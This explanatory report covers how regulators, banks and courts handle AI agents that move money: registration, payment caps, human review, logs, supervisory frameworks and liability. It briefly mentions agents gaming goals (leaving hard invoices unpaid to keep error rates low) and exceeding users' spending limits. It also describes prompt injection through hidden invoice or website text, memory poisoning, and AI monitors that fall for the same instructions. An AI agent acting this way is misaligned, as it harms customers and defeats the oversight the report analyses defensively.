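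Cutting off access to a model is effective against an agent that needs the most capable models, which are mostly available only through their developers. An agent that can work with a less capable model could switch to a downloaded one and continue, perhaps with more mistakes. All these companies also risk blocking the wrong customer. A wallet address does not show whether a person or an agent controls it, and a small business that loses access to its money by mistake may be unable to pay its staff.

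### A registered owner, a bond or a ban

One proposal would require every agent that handles money to have a registered owner. Tomašev and colleagues discuss digital certificates that a trusted organisation signs and can cancel. A seller's software would check the certificate before accepting an agent's payment. Governments could also make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. This would put pressure on the businesses an agent needs, even if nobody could find its creator.

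The law would also have to define the owner, since one person may write an agent, another launch it and a third fund it. Allen and colleagues point to the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of crypto payments. The argument there was about who kept the service running, not who first wrote the code. Someone who launches an agent and then leaves it to run by itself might therefore escape responsibility. A simpler rule would hold whoever launches an agent responsible until another registered owner takes over.

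Privacy is a serious objection. Blockchain payments are public, so anyone who learned which address belonged to a registered owner could read that address's whole payment history. Allen and colleagues describe a partial remedy called a zero-knowledge proof, which would let an agent prove that it was on an approved list without revealing which entry was its own. A court could still ask the registry for the owner's name. But an unregistered agent could pose as a human customer, and to prevent this, sellers would have to verify that their customers are human. Tomašev and colleagues mention systems that do this with iris scans or through a network of acquaintances. Many shoppers would object to either, particularly those who have never used an agent.

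Registration alone would not guarantee that a victim got paid. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could have a limited legal status under which people could sue it, and courts could seize its money and require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside for possible victims). They warn against giving agents full legal personhood, because owners could use it to avoid liability. Anyone who helped deploy the agent or profited from it should stay liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

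The size of the bond is hard to set. If an agent can spend $500 a day and its owner would notice a problem within a week, a $3,500 bond would cover the money it could misspend, but not all the harm it could do to others. The Qwen agent had $300 and billed strangers for over 40 times as much. A bond large enough for such cases would cost a bank little but might stop a student from running an agent that buys $20 of data a month. Insurance would spread the cost, though insurers have little experience on which to base a price. An exemption for agents that spend very little would help the student, but one person could then run a thousand of them without a bond.

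A ban on agents without owners would be simpler and would give authorities clear grounds to shut them down. Most legitimate companies would obey it, but they have little reason to release such agents anyway. Qu and colleagues argue that people who act out of ideology, curiosity or malice may ignore the law, since releasing an agent is cheap and hard to trace. A ban on all agents with crypto wallets would be easier to define, but it would also prohibit agents that have responsible owners and strict spending limits.

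All three proposals are weaker across borders. An agent could rent a server in a country with no registry, use a downloaded model and sell to customers who don't ask for a certificate. The US could still put pressure on the foreign companies involved, because many of them need American banks or dollar stablecoins. It already uses access to the dollar to enforce sanctions abroad, but those target people and companies that can change their behaviour to get off the list. A foreign cloud company might do so, but sanctions give the US little leverage over an agent that runs on hijacked television boxes and has no business to lose.

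## What controls can bank supervisors ask for around an agent?

A bank is much easier to hold responsible than an agent on a hijacked device, because it has a licence, named executives and a supervisor. The supervisor's examiners can read the bank's records, question its staff and press for changes before anything goes wrong. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, including agents.

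Suppose a bank has an agent that pays supplier invoices for its business customers. Each payment goes through several controls in turn, and each control can fail.

### Purpose and permissions

Before the agent starts work, the bank writes down what it is for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may record under the OCC framework, including what the agent should and should not do, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review its work or suspend the agent. For the invoice agent, the bank might write that the agent pays known suppliers and never changes a supplier's account number.

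A written purpose helps most against an agent that pursues a goal nobody intended, because staff can compare the agent's behaviour with the document. Naming an owner at the bank makes somebody accountable for the agent. But a document cannot stop a payment, and it may describe the wrong goal. The lender in the first section wanted fewer overdue loans and would have written that down as the purpose, so the agent that extended the due dates would have complied with it.

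An agent's stated purpose can also go out of date when staff give it new tasks or a supplier updates the model it runs on. The OCC suggests that banks revisit the document after a material change, but they can do this only if they know about the change.

Permissions turn part of that document into limits that the bank's systems enforce. If the agent's login cannot change account numbers in the supplier records, hidden text in an invoice cannot make the agent change them. Permissions are therefore a strong defence against hijacking and also limit the damage from a malfunction.

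Limits on each agent's permissions can fail when harmless permissions combine. Suppose one agent can update supplier records but not make payments, and another can pay any supplier on record but not edit the records. A fraudster who tricks the first agent into changing a supplier's account number will receive the second agent's next payment to that supplier, even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. The Dubai Financial Services Authority says in its 2026 paper that a firm needs to control the intended outcome as well as the permitted actions. Here, the bank could hold any payment to an account number that has changed in the past week.

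Longer chains of agents make this harder. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, points out that each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so errors spread. It cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but gives no details of the set-up.

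### Payment caps

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the invoice agent may send up to $10,000 per payment and can send 60 payments a minute. A fraudster hijacks it, and staff take 15 minutes to notice and stop it. The largest possible loss is the payment limit times the payments per minute times the minutes until someone stops the agent:

$10,000 × 60 × 15 = $9 million

The limit on each payment does not help much, because the agent can make more payments. A cumulative cap limits the total. With a cap of $250,000, an agent making one $10,000 payment per second reaches the cap in 25 seconds, and the payment system refuses every payment after that. The loss cannot exceed $250,000, no matter how fast the agent works or how slowly the staff react.

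| Payments per minute | Largest loss in 15 minutes without a cumulative cap | Largest loss with a $250,000 cap | Time staff have to stop the agent before it can lose $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 25 minutes |
| 60 | $9 million | $250,000 | 25 seconds |
| 600 | $90 million | $250,000 | 2.5 seconds |

A cap on how much an agent can send works equally well against a malfunction and a hijack, since it applies whatever the reason for the payment. But the bank has to decide when the cap resets and which agents share it. If a $250,000 cap resets every day and nobody notices a theft for ten days, the loss can reach $2.5 million. If the bank runs 40 agents and each has its own $250,000 daily cap, an attacker who controls them all can take $10 million in a day.

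The cap can also block legitimate payments. If a customer's genuine invoices come to $5 million a day, a daily cap of $250,000 would stop the agent early in the morning, while a cap of $5 million would allow a large theft. The bank could set a high cap for accounts the customer has paid before and a low one for new accounts. A hijacker could still send large sums to the usual suppliers, but would have little reason to.

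A cap on payments doesn't protect against an agent that wrongly refuses to pay. If the invoice agent treats every supplier as a fraudster, it stays under any cap, but the suppliers go unpaid.

### Human approval and monitoring

A person who approves each payment could in theory catch all the problems above. If a proper check takes one minute, this is realistic at one payment a minute. At 60 payments a minute, the bank would need 60 people working without a break.

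A bank would probably not hire enough people to review each payment carefully. It would more likely ask one person to approve payments in batches or glance at each for a second. A reviewer who has just approved 1,000 correct invoices has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. The bank's records would then show that a human approved every payment, even though the approval protects nobody.

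Many firms require human approval only for payments above a threshold. If the threshold is $5,000, a hijacked agent can send any number of $4,999 payments without review. Human approval works better combined with a cap on the agent's total payments. When the agent reaches the cap, a person must review what it has done before allowing more. The reviewer makes a few decisions a day and has time to think about each.

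The other option is a human on the loop. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC defines this as a person with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. At 60 payments a minute, that person would have to notice the fraud, understand it and stop the agent within 25 seconds to do as well as the cap (see the last column of the table). Monitoring suits slower work, such as payments that settle overnight.

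Staff can also check a sample of payments afterwards. Checking a random 5% gives them a 5% chance of finding a single fraudulent payment and about a 72% chance of finding at least one of 25 (1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72). Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a repeated error, but the money may already be gone.

In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the recommendations reflect the limits of human review at scale and point banks toward using AI to monitor other AI. An AI monitor can keep up with any number of payments. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but nobody was trying to deceive it. A monitor that reads the same invoice as the agent may follow the same hidden instruction, especially if both run on the same model.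 It would be safer to show the monitor only the payee, the amount and the payment history.

### Logs

Logs mainly address the lack of accountability. A good log records each instruction, the documents the agent read, the actions it took, the model version and the name of anyone who gave approval. If a payment goes wrong, investigators can trace it to a particular invoice and to the employee who gave the agent access. Someone reading the logs may also notice that the agent is pursuing an unintended goal, such as keeping its error rate low by leaving every difficult invoice unpaid.

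A log records what an agent does but does not stop it, and may be too long for people to read. An agent that makes 60 payments a minute makes 86,400 a day. Even with an excellent average of 99.9% correct, it would make about 86 wrong payments a day, worth up to $860,000. The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

An attacker may also try to delete the evidence, so the bank should store the log where neither the agent nor its users can change it. The log creates a privacy problem because it contains customers' invoices and bank details. Keeping years of records helps investigators, but it also means a thief could steal more data.

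The bank also cannot log an agent it does not know about. American Banker's article asks whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. An employee who connects a personal agent to a work mailbox may leave no record the bank can read. The article also cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

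### Suspension and recovery

When something goes wrong, the bank needs to suspend the agent. Trading firms use kill switches for this, but a payment agent can be harder to stop because customers depend on it. If the bank has moved its invoice staff to other jobs, suppliers go unpaid while the agent is suspended. A manager who gets a worrying alert may therefore wait for more evidence while the agent keeps making payments. Having another way to pay invoices makes it easier for the manager to suspend the agent early.

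Suspending an agent can stop a malfunction or hijack, but only after somebody notices it. Suspension also fails if the agent keeps acting through a login the bank forgot to cancel.

An agent may stop halfway through a task. It might have marked an invoice as paid and told the supplier the money was coming without having sent it. The Dubai Financial Services Authority treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes as part of recovery. In the invoice example, staff would have to compare the agent's records with the payments that left the bank.

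Restarting the agent can also bring the problem back. Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and an attacker can plant false information in them, which security experts call memory poisoning. *Response to Consultation*, fraud specialist Stephen T's reply to the FSB, lists this among the risks the FSB identified. If the invoice agent has noted that a supplier "now uses a new account", it may pay the fraudster again after the restart. The bank needs to restore a copy of the notes from before the attack or restart the agent without any.

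Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have begun to press banks for better recovery plans because they fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank told the reporters that major damage was possible within six months.

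### The US guidance that left agents out

In 2011, long before banks used agents, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued a standard for computer models. Banks had relied on models that underestimated their losses in the 2008 crisis. The regulators asked banks to test and monitor their models and have independent staff challenge the results. According to American Banker's article, the standard gave each model a named owner and an independent validator.

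On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with new guidance, published by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and by the Fed as SR 26-2. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expected the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

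The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether borrowers will repay, but not an agent that sends their money. But the agencies said in a footnote, quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

American Banker's article accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank would have to work out the answer itself. The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but do not appear to have done so by early December.

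Examiners started asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. They were doing so during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Anand and colleagues reported that three leading US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese models, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

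State regulators also acted before the OCC. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the largest banks mostly have national charters. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### What the OCC framework adds

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54. It groups 16 areas of control into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance means evidence that the other controls work, such as tests, internal audits and checks on suppliers.

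Under the risk pillar, a bank may classify an agent by the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than the agent's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Banks may also consider whether an action is reversible. The invoice agent would therefore warrant tighter control if it used instant payments than if it used a slower network that let the bank cancel payments.

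The framework does not require banks to do any of this. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and should adjust their work to the bank's size. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It applies only to OCC examiners, not to those of the Fed or the FDIC.

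An examiner can still object to a dangerous agent, because banks have a legal duty to operate safely and soundly. The OCC's rule on guidance (reproduced by CustomsMobile) bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may use guidance to give examples of safe conduct and may criticise specific practices that could harm the bank or its customers. In the invoice example, an examiner could write that the bank might lose $9 million in 15 minutes because nothing limits the agent's total payments, but not that the bank had broken Bulletin 2026-54.

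The more serious a problem must be before an examiner can raise it, the less useful this power is. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. At a bank with $1 trillion in assets, a weakness in one agent that could lead to a $9 million loss may look minor, even if agents that handle much larger payments have the same weakness.

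### Rules in other countries

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than the OCC in telling firms what it expects. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Fintech News Singapore confirms that MAS intended the guidelines to cover agents. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. A breach of MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm.

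Firms may replace their current agents in the two years before the last requirements begin. They do not have to wait, because a practical toolkit that covers agents is already available. A group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms published it with the regulator in March, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

The EU has binding rules, but it did not write them with agents in mind. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their systems, keep backups and report major incidents. The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the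 high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027. In August 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities called for stronger governance and more consistent supervision of cyber risks from advanced AI, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported.

Britain relies mainly on rules that apply to any technology. Banks must make a named senior manager responsible for each main area of the business, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. At least on paper, this makes someone accountable for an agent. Banks must also show that they can keep disruption to important services within limits they set in advance. But the FCA has warned that firms' existing cyber controls cannot keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms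 can cope with*).

| Place | Main documents | Do they address agents directly? | Are they binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OCC framework for examiners | Yes | No |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines | Yes, along with other AI | No, but MAS can consider a breach |
| EU | Digital Operational Resilience Act and AI Act | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Rules on senior managers and resilience | No | Yes |
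| Dubai | Research paper by the regulator | Yes | No |

The Dubai paper has the weakest legal status, since the regulator published it for research and discussion, not as policy. Examiners can still use it to question a bank. It considers the whole system, including an agent's access and authority, not just the model, and groups the risks under speed, reach, authority and trust. For the invoice agent, an examiner might ask whether the bank could fix a security flaw before an attacker used it (speed) and which outside services the agent depends on (reach). The examiner might also ask whether the agent's payments match what customers wanted (authority) and whether the bank could rely on its records after an attack (trust). The OCC's pillars address many of the same issues but are closer to how a bank already divides its work.

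The FSB is trying to set a common approach with its 12 practices. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that they cover governance, the AI life cycle, cyber risk and suppliers, and that the FSB planned a final version for October 2026. The FSB has no legal powers, so it can do little more than urge firms to act. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that it "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards for agents.

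### Principles or fixed requirements?

Most of these regulators prefer principles, which describe a goal and leave the method to the bank. Agents change quickly, so a detailed rule may soon be out of date. Banks also differ in size, and a cumulative cap of $250,000 might be far too high for a small rural bank but would stop a large bank's agent within minutes. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance stopped short of rules.

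Uniform rules could also create a new weakness. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns the FSB of "correlated control failure", in which many institutions rely on similar tools to check their AI and the checks fail together. If a rule led every bank to buy the same AI monitor, a method of evading it at one bank would work at all the others.

The case for fixed requirements starts with banks' incentives. A bank that slows its agent with strict controls may lose customers to a faster rival, while other banks and their customers share the losses from a serious failure. A principle such as "appropriate oversight" lets a bank under this pressure decide that one person clicking "approve" is enough, and an examiner who disagrees has to argue the point at each bank separately. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September, before the OCC published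 its framework, that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance.

The two approaches suit different controls. A regulator could require a cumulative cap on every agent that sends payments, enforced outside the model, and let the bank choose the amount. The requirement would still work if the technology changed, because it does not depend on how the agent works. A bank might set the cap so high that it never applied, but an examiner could compare it with the total the agent sends on its busiest normal day and ask for an explanation. A fixed rule on human approval would be harder to write well, because requiring a person to check each payment carefully is much more difficult than requiring them to approve it.

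## Who is liable when a customer's agent makes a bad payment?

Supervisors can press a bank to limit its own agents, but customers may also give an outside company's agent access to their accounts. If that agent makes a bad payment, who bears the loss under US law depends on how the agent paid.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent, run by a technology company (the provider), to buy a flight for under $400. The agent finds a fake airline website with hidden text claiming that every booking needs a refundable deposit, and pays $4,000. No ticket arrives and the website disappears. The fraudster owes the customer the money, but nobody can find them, so somebody else has to bear the loss.

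### Payments from a consumer's bank account

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

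These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The flight payment seems to fit, since the agent had authority to spend $400, not $4,000, and the customer got nothing.

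But the definition leaves out transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make them.

The rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which does not obviously include software, so a customer could argue that the exception doesn't cover an agent. But if the agent is only a tool, the bank can reply that the customer used it to make the payment. If the "person" is the agent's provider, the exception could apply because the customer gave that company access. Either way, the customer probably bears the $4,000 loss.

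Lawyers disagree about how settled the split of liability between customer and bank is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats it as largely settled in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as an open question, even though the association's members would gain from Goodwin's reading, and notes that the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised.

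The strength of the customer's claim also depends on how the fraud happened. If the agent had agreed to pay $390 and the website took $4,000, the claim would be much stronger, because neither the customer nor the agent would have accepted the higher price. It would also be much stronger if the website stole the card number and used it later. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* state that a consumer has not "furnished" access to an account if a fraudster tricked them into revealing the account details.

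Giving an agent access therefore weakens the customer's protection most when an outsider hijacks the agent. If a hacker steals the customer's password from a company's computers and sends themselves $4,000, the transfer is unauthorised under the CFPB's guidance. If the hacker instead tricks the agent into sending the money, the bank can argue that the payment came from an agent the customer had given access to the account. A careful customer who chooses a well-reviewed agent may therefore have less protection than one who writes their PIN on their debit card, because carelessness does not raise the limit on a customer's liability under Regulation E.

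The customer may be able to get a refund in two other ways. First, banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes under the rules on errors. Second, if the agent paid by debit card, the card network's rules may allow a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. Chargebacks are not available for direct transfers from an account. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) counts them among the main protections against an agent's mistakes.

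### Credit cards and business wires

The customer is probably safest paying by credit card. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it counts a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

Actual authority is what the customer told the agent it could do, which in this case is to spend up to $400. Implied authority covers whatever the task normally requires, such as paying a booking fee. Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe from the customer's conduct. A real airline that receives valid card details cannot see the $400 limit, so it might reasonably assume that the agent could spend $4,000. A fraudster who planted false instructions could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent had authority to pay.

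The customer may not have to win that argument, because cardholders can also dispute a charge for something that never arrived. Goodwin says that the card issuer must credit the customer after a reasonable investigation, and that in practice the seller bears the loss. Here the seller was a fake airline that has disappeared, so the company that processed its card payments would probably bear the loss instead.

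Recovering the money would be harder if the agent had bought a $4,000 first-class ticket from a real airline. The customer could not claim that the ticket never arrived, and apparent authority favours the airline. That would leave the customer to rely on the airline's refund policy or a claim against the provider.

If a small company's agent pays by wire, the rules for business payment orders in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code apply. All 50 states have adopted these rules in nearly the same form. The bank and the company can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the company, even if nobody authorised it. The exception is when the company can prove that the fraudster did not get in through its staff or systems, but a company that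 gave the agent its login would struggle to prove that.

The company can protect itself by agreeing with its bank on a stricter procedure, such as a phone call before any payment to a new payee. If the bank skipped the call, it would normally bear the loss.

| How the agent paid | Main legal question | Who probably bears the $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank account | Did the customer give the agent access? | The customer, unless a card network's rules allow a chargeback |
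| Credit card | Did the agent have authority, and did the ticket arrive? | The seller's side |
| Business wire | Did the bank follow the agreed security procedure? | The company |

### What the courts have not decided

The customer can also claim against the provider, whose agent ignored an explicit limit. Goodwin considers this kind of dispute the least settled, because it depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The flight case is easier than most because the limit was explicit. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never said the ticket had to be usable, so it is unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority.

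A customer with a good claim may still not find it worth pursuing, because legal fees can exceed the amount at stake and most online services use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium on agent payments in autumn 2025 doubted that many consumers would sue over small losses.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* observed in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the law of agency to autonomous AI. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported in November 2026 that lawyers thought agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. An older law in most states lets two computer programs form a contract even if no human reviewed it, so a customer probably can't escape a purchase just by saying that only software agreed to it.

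The Center for Data Innovation wants the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers can dispute agents' purchases as they dispute other electronic payments. The payments company Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September it was not the time for new laws on agents, though he warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame.

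### How a bank could check what an agent may do

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle, or would never arise, if the bank knew about the $400 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same problem between businesses. A company's treasury agent instructs a bank's payment agent, but the limits on both agents' authority are in paper documents and separate systems that neither agent can read during the transaction.

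A better system would give the agent its own login instead of the customer's password, so the bank could recognise the agent and cut it off without locking out the customer. The customer's phone would then create a record such as "one flight to Denver, at most $400, by Friday" and sign it with a private key. Changing the $400 to $4,000 would invalidate the signature. The agent would send this record with the payment, and the bank or card network would refuse any amount above the limit.

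Google announced a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses signed "mandates" to record what the customer asked for and what the agent is about to buy. Visa requires agent providers to register with its network, verify the user's instructions, enforce matching limits and keep records, according to Goodwin. Mastercard has developed card tokens that link a payment to a particular agent. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that American Express also has a framework, and that the standards body EMVCo is working on how its global card specifications can support agents. For bank transfers, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends FAPI, an existing security standard for high-risk financial connections.

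A signed limit would stop the $4,000 payment, but not a $399 payment to a fake website. To catch that, the bank or network would also have to check the seller. The limit is no use if the customer asks for a flight at "a reasonable price", because a computer has no figure to compare with the payment. The customer also has to sign on a device that the agent cannot control, or a hijacked agent could approve its own spending.

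The record can also count against the customer. A customer who clicks through a default limit of $5,000 has given the bank good evidence that they authorised the $4,000 payment. The protection also works only if the agent pays through a system that checks the record. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will use new payment systems, including stablecoins, that lack the card networks' protections.

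Private rules may matter more than court decisions for some time. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the networks' choices will determine how companies classify and dispute agents' payments long before courts or legislatures settle the legal questions. But Suresh says the frameworks still leave it largely undecided who bears the loss.

### Why banks shut out other companies' agents

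In autumn 2026, several large banks restricted third-party AI agents' access to customer accounts rather than wait for these systems. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) and *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describe the US restrictions. *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a Canadian one.

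| Institution | Restriction on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No access until it has built its own tools to protect customers |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits until it is clear who is liable |
| Citigroup | No logins or transactions, but read-only access through some data-sharing companies |
| Wells Fargo | Locked out of customer accounts |
| Morgan Stanley | No access to its platforms |
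| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents blocked |
| Royal Bank of Canada | No direct access to online banking |

The banks mainly cite security and liability. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and wants customers to be able to trace any money an agent has moved. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the firm wanted control over how customers log in, though it had not had to block many agents.

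There is less evidence that outside agents have already misbehaved. Axios reported on 22 October that some appeared to have acted beyond their users' instructions in bank accounts. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and Morgan Stanley had seen no such cases. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced their restrictions more than a week before the Axios report.

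The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, so a customer with $10,000 earns $10 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 4% would earn the customer $400. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

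This is the basis of the competition objection, that banks are using safety as a reason to stop customers from finding better rates. The banks can answer that they use cheap deposits to fund loans, and that a sudden outflow could hurt borrowers and even start a run. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. But neither point justifies stopping an agent from preparing a transfer that the customer personally approves. A bank that cared only about safety would let outside agents do this once it could identify them. Beliūnas reports that some of the blocking banks are helping Meta design an official way for its assistant to connect, which suggests that the ban may not last. Smaller providers may have to wait longer than Meta for access.

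Blocking agents does not settle who pays when one gets in with a customer's password. Michelle (2026) reported in November that large banks were telling customers they might have to pay for agents' mistakes (*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bans any contract that waives a consumer's rights under the Act, so such a warning is accurate only where Regulation E already leaves the customer liable. PYMNTS (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' policies on AI agents (*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*). A day later, it reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

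### Who would owe a duty of loyalty?

Senator Warner's June letter asked the Treasury to examine how existing law divides liability between customers and banks. His proposed duty of loyalty instead addresses the risk that an agent works for someone other than its user. Suppose the flight agent finds one ticket for $310 and another for $390, and the second airline pays the agent's provider a $30 commission. The agent can buy the $390 ticket and still follow the customer's instructions.

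A fiduciary could not do this without the customer's informed consent. The Consumer Bankers Association compares such an agent to a real estate agent who is paid by someone other than the homebuyer and must tell the buyer so. A duty of loyalty would also cover a provider that sent customers only to its business partners, or one that told an airline the customer was willing to pay $400. It would also cover a bank whose agent left a customer's savings earning 0.1% because moving them would cost the bank money.

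Software can't pay damages, so a person or company would have to owe the duty. The provider that deploys the agent is the most natural choice, because it deals with the customer and chooses how the agent makes money. The developer that trained the model may not know who the customer is or which commissions the provider receives, and the customer's bank may only have carried out the payment. If a bank or developer offers an agent directly to customers, it is also the deployer and should owe the same duty. A developer that secretly trained its model to favour certain sellers should also be liable, since the deployer might have no way of finding out.

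Participants at the association's symposium thought a provider that claimed to act for the consumer while hiding its loyalty to a third party could already be guilty of deception. A fiduciary duty would go further by requiring consent to conflicts of interest, but providers could bury the request in terms of service that hardly anyone reads. The duty would be stronger if the law banned some conflicts outright, such as telling a seller the customer's maximum price.

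A duty of loyalty alone would not let the customer recover the $4,000, because the agent was acting on the customer's behalf when it relied on the fake website. Human fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, and the customer would need that duty to apply here.

### Four ways to assign the loss

The liability rule affects how hard each party tries to prevent fraud. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a year, and 100 of them are frauds costing $4,000 each, or $400,000 in total. The provider could spend $150,000 a year asking customers to confirm any purchase from an unfamiliar seller, which would prevent 75 of the frauds and $300,000 in losses.

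Under strict liability, the provider pays for every fraud, however careful it was. It would introduce the check, because its total cost would fall from $400,000 to $250,000, of which $100,000 would cover the remaining frauds. It would also keep looking for other measures that cost less than the losses they prevent. It could recover the $100,000 by charging 10 cents more per purchase. But customers would have less reason to give careful instructions, and the provider might refuse to buy from small, unfamiliar airlines.

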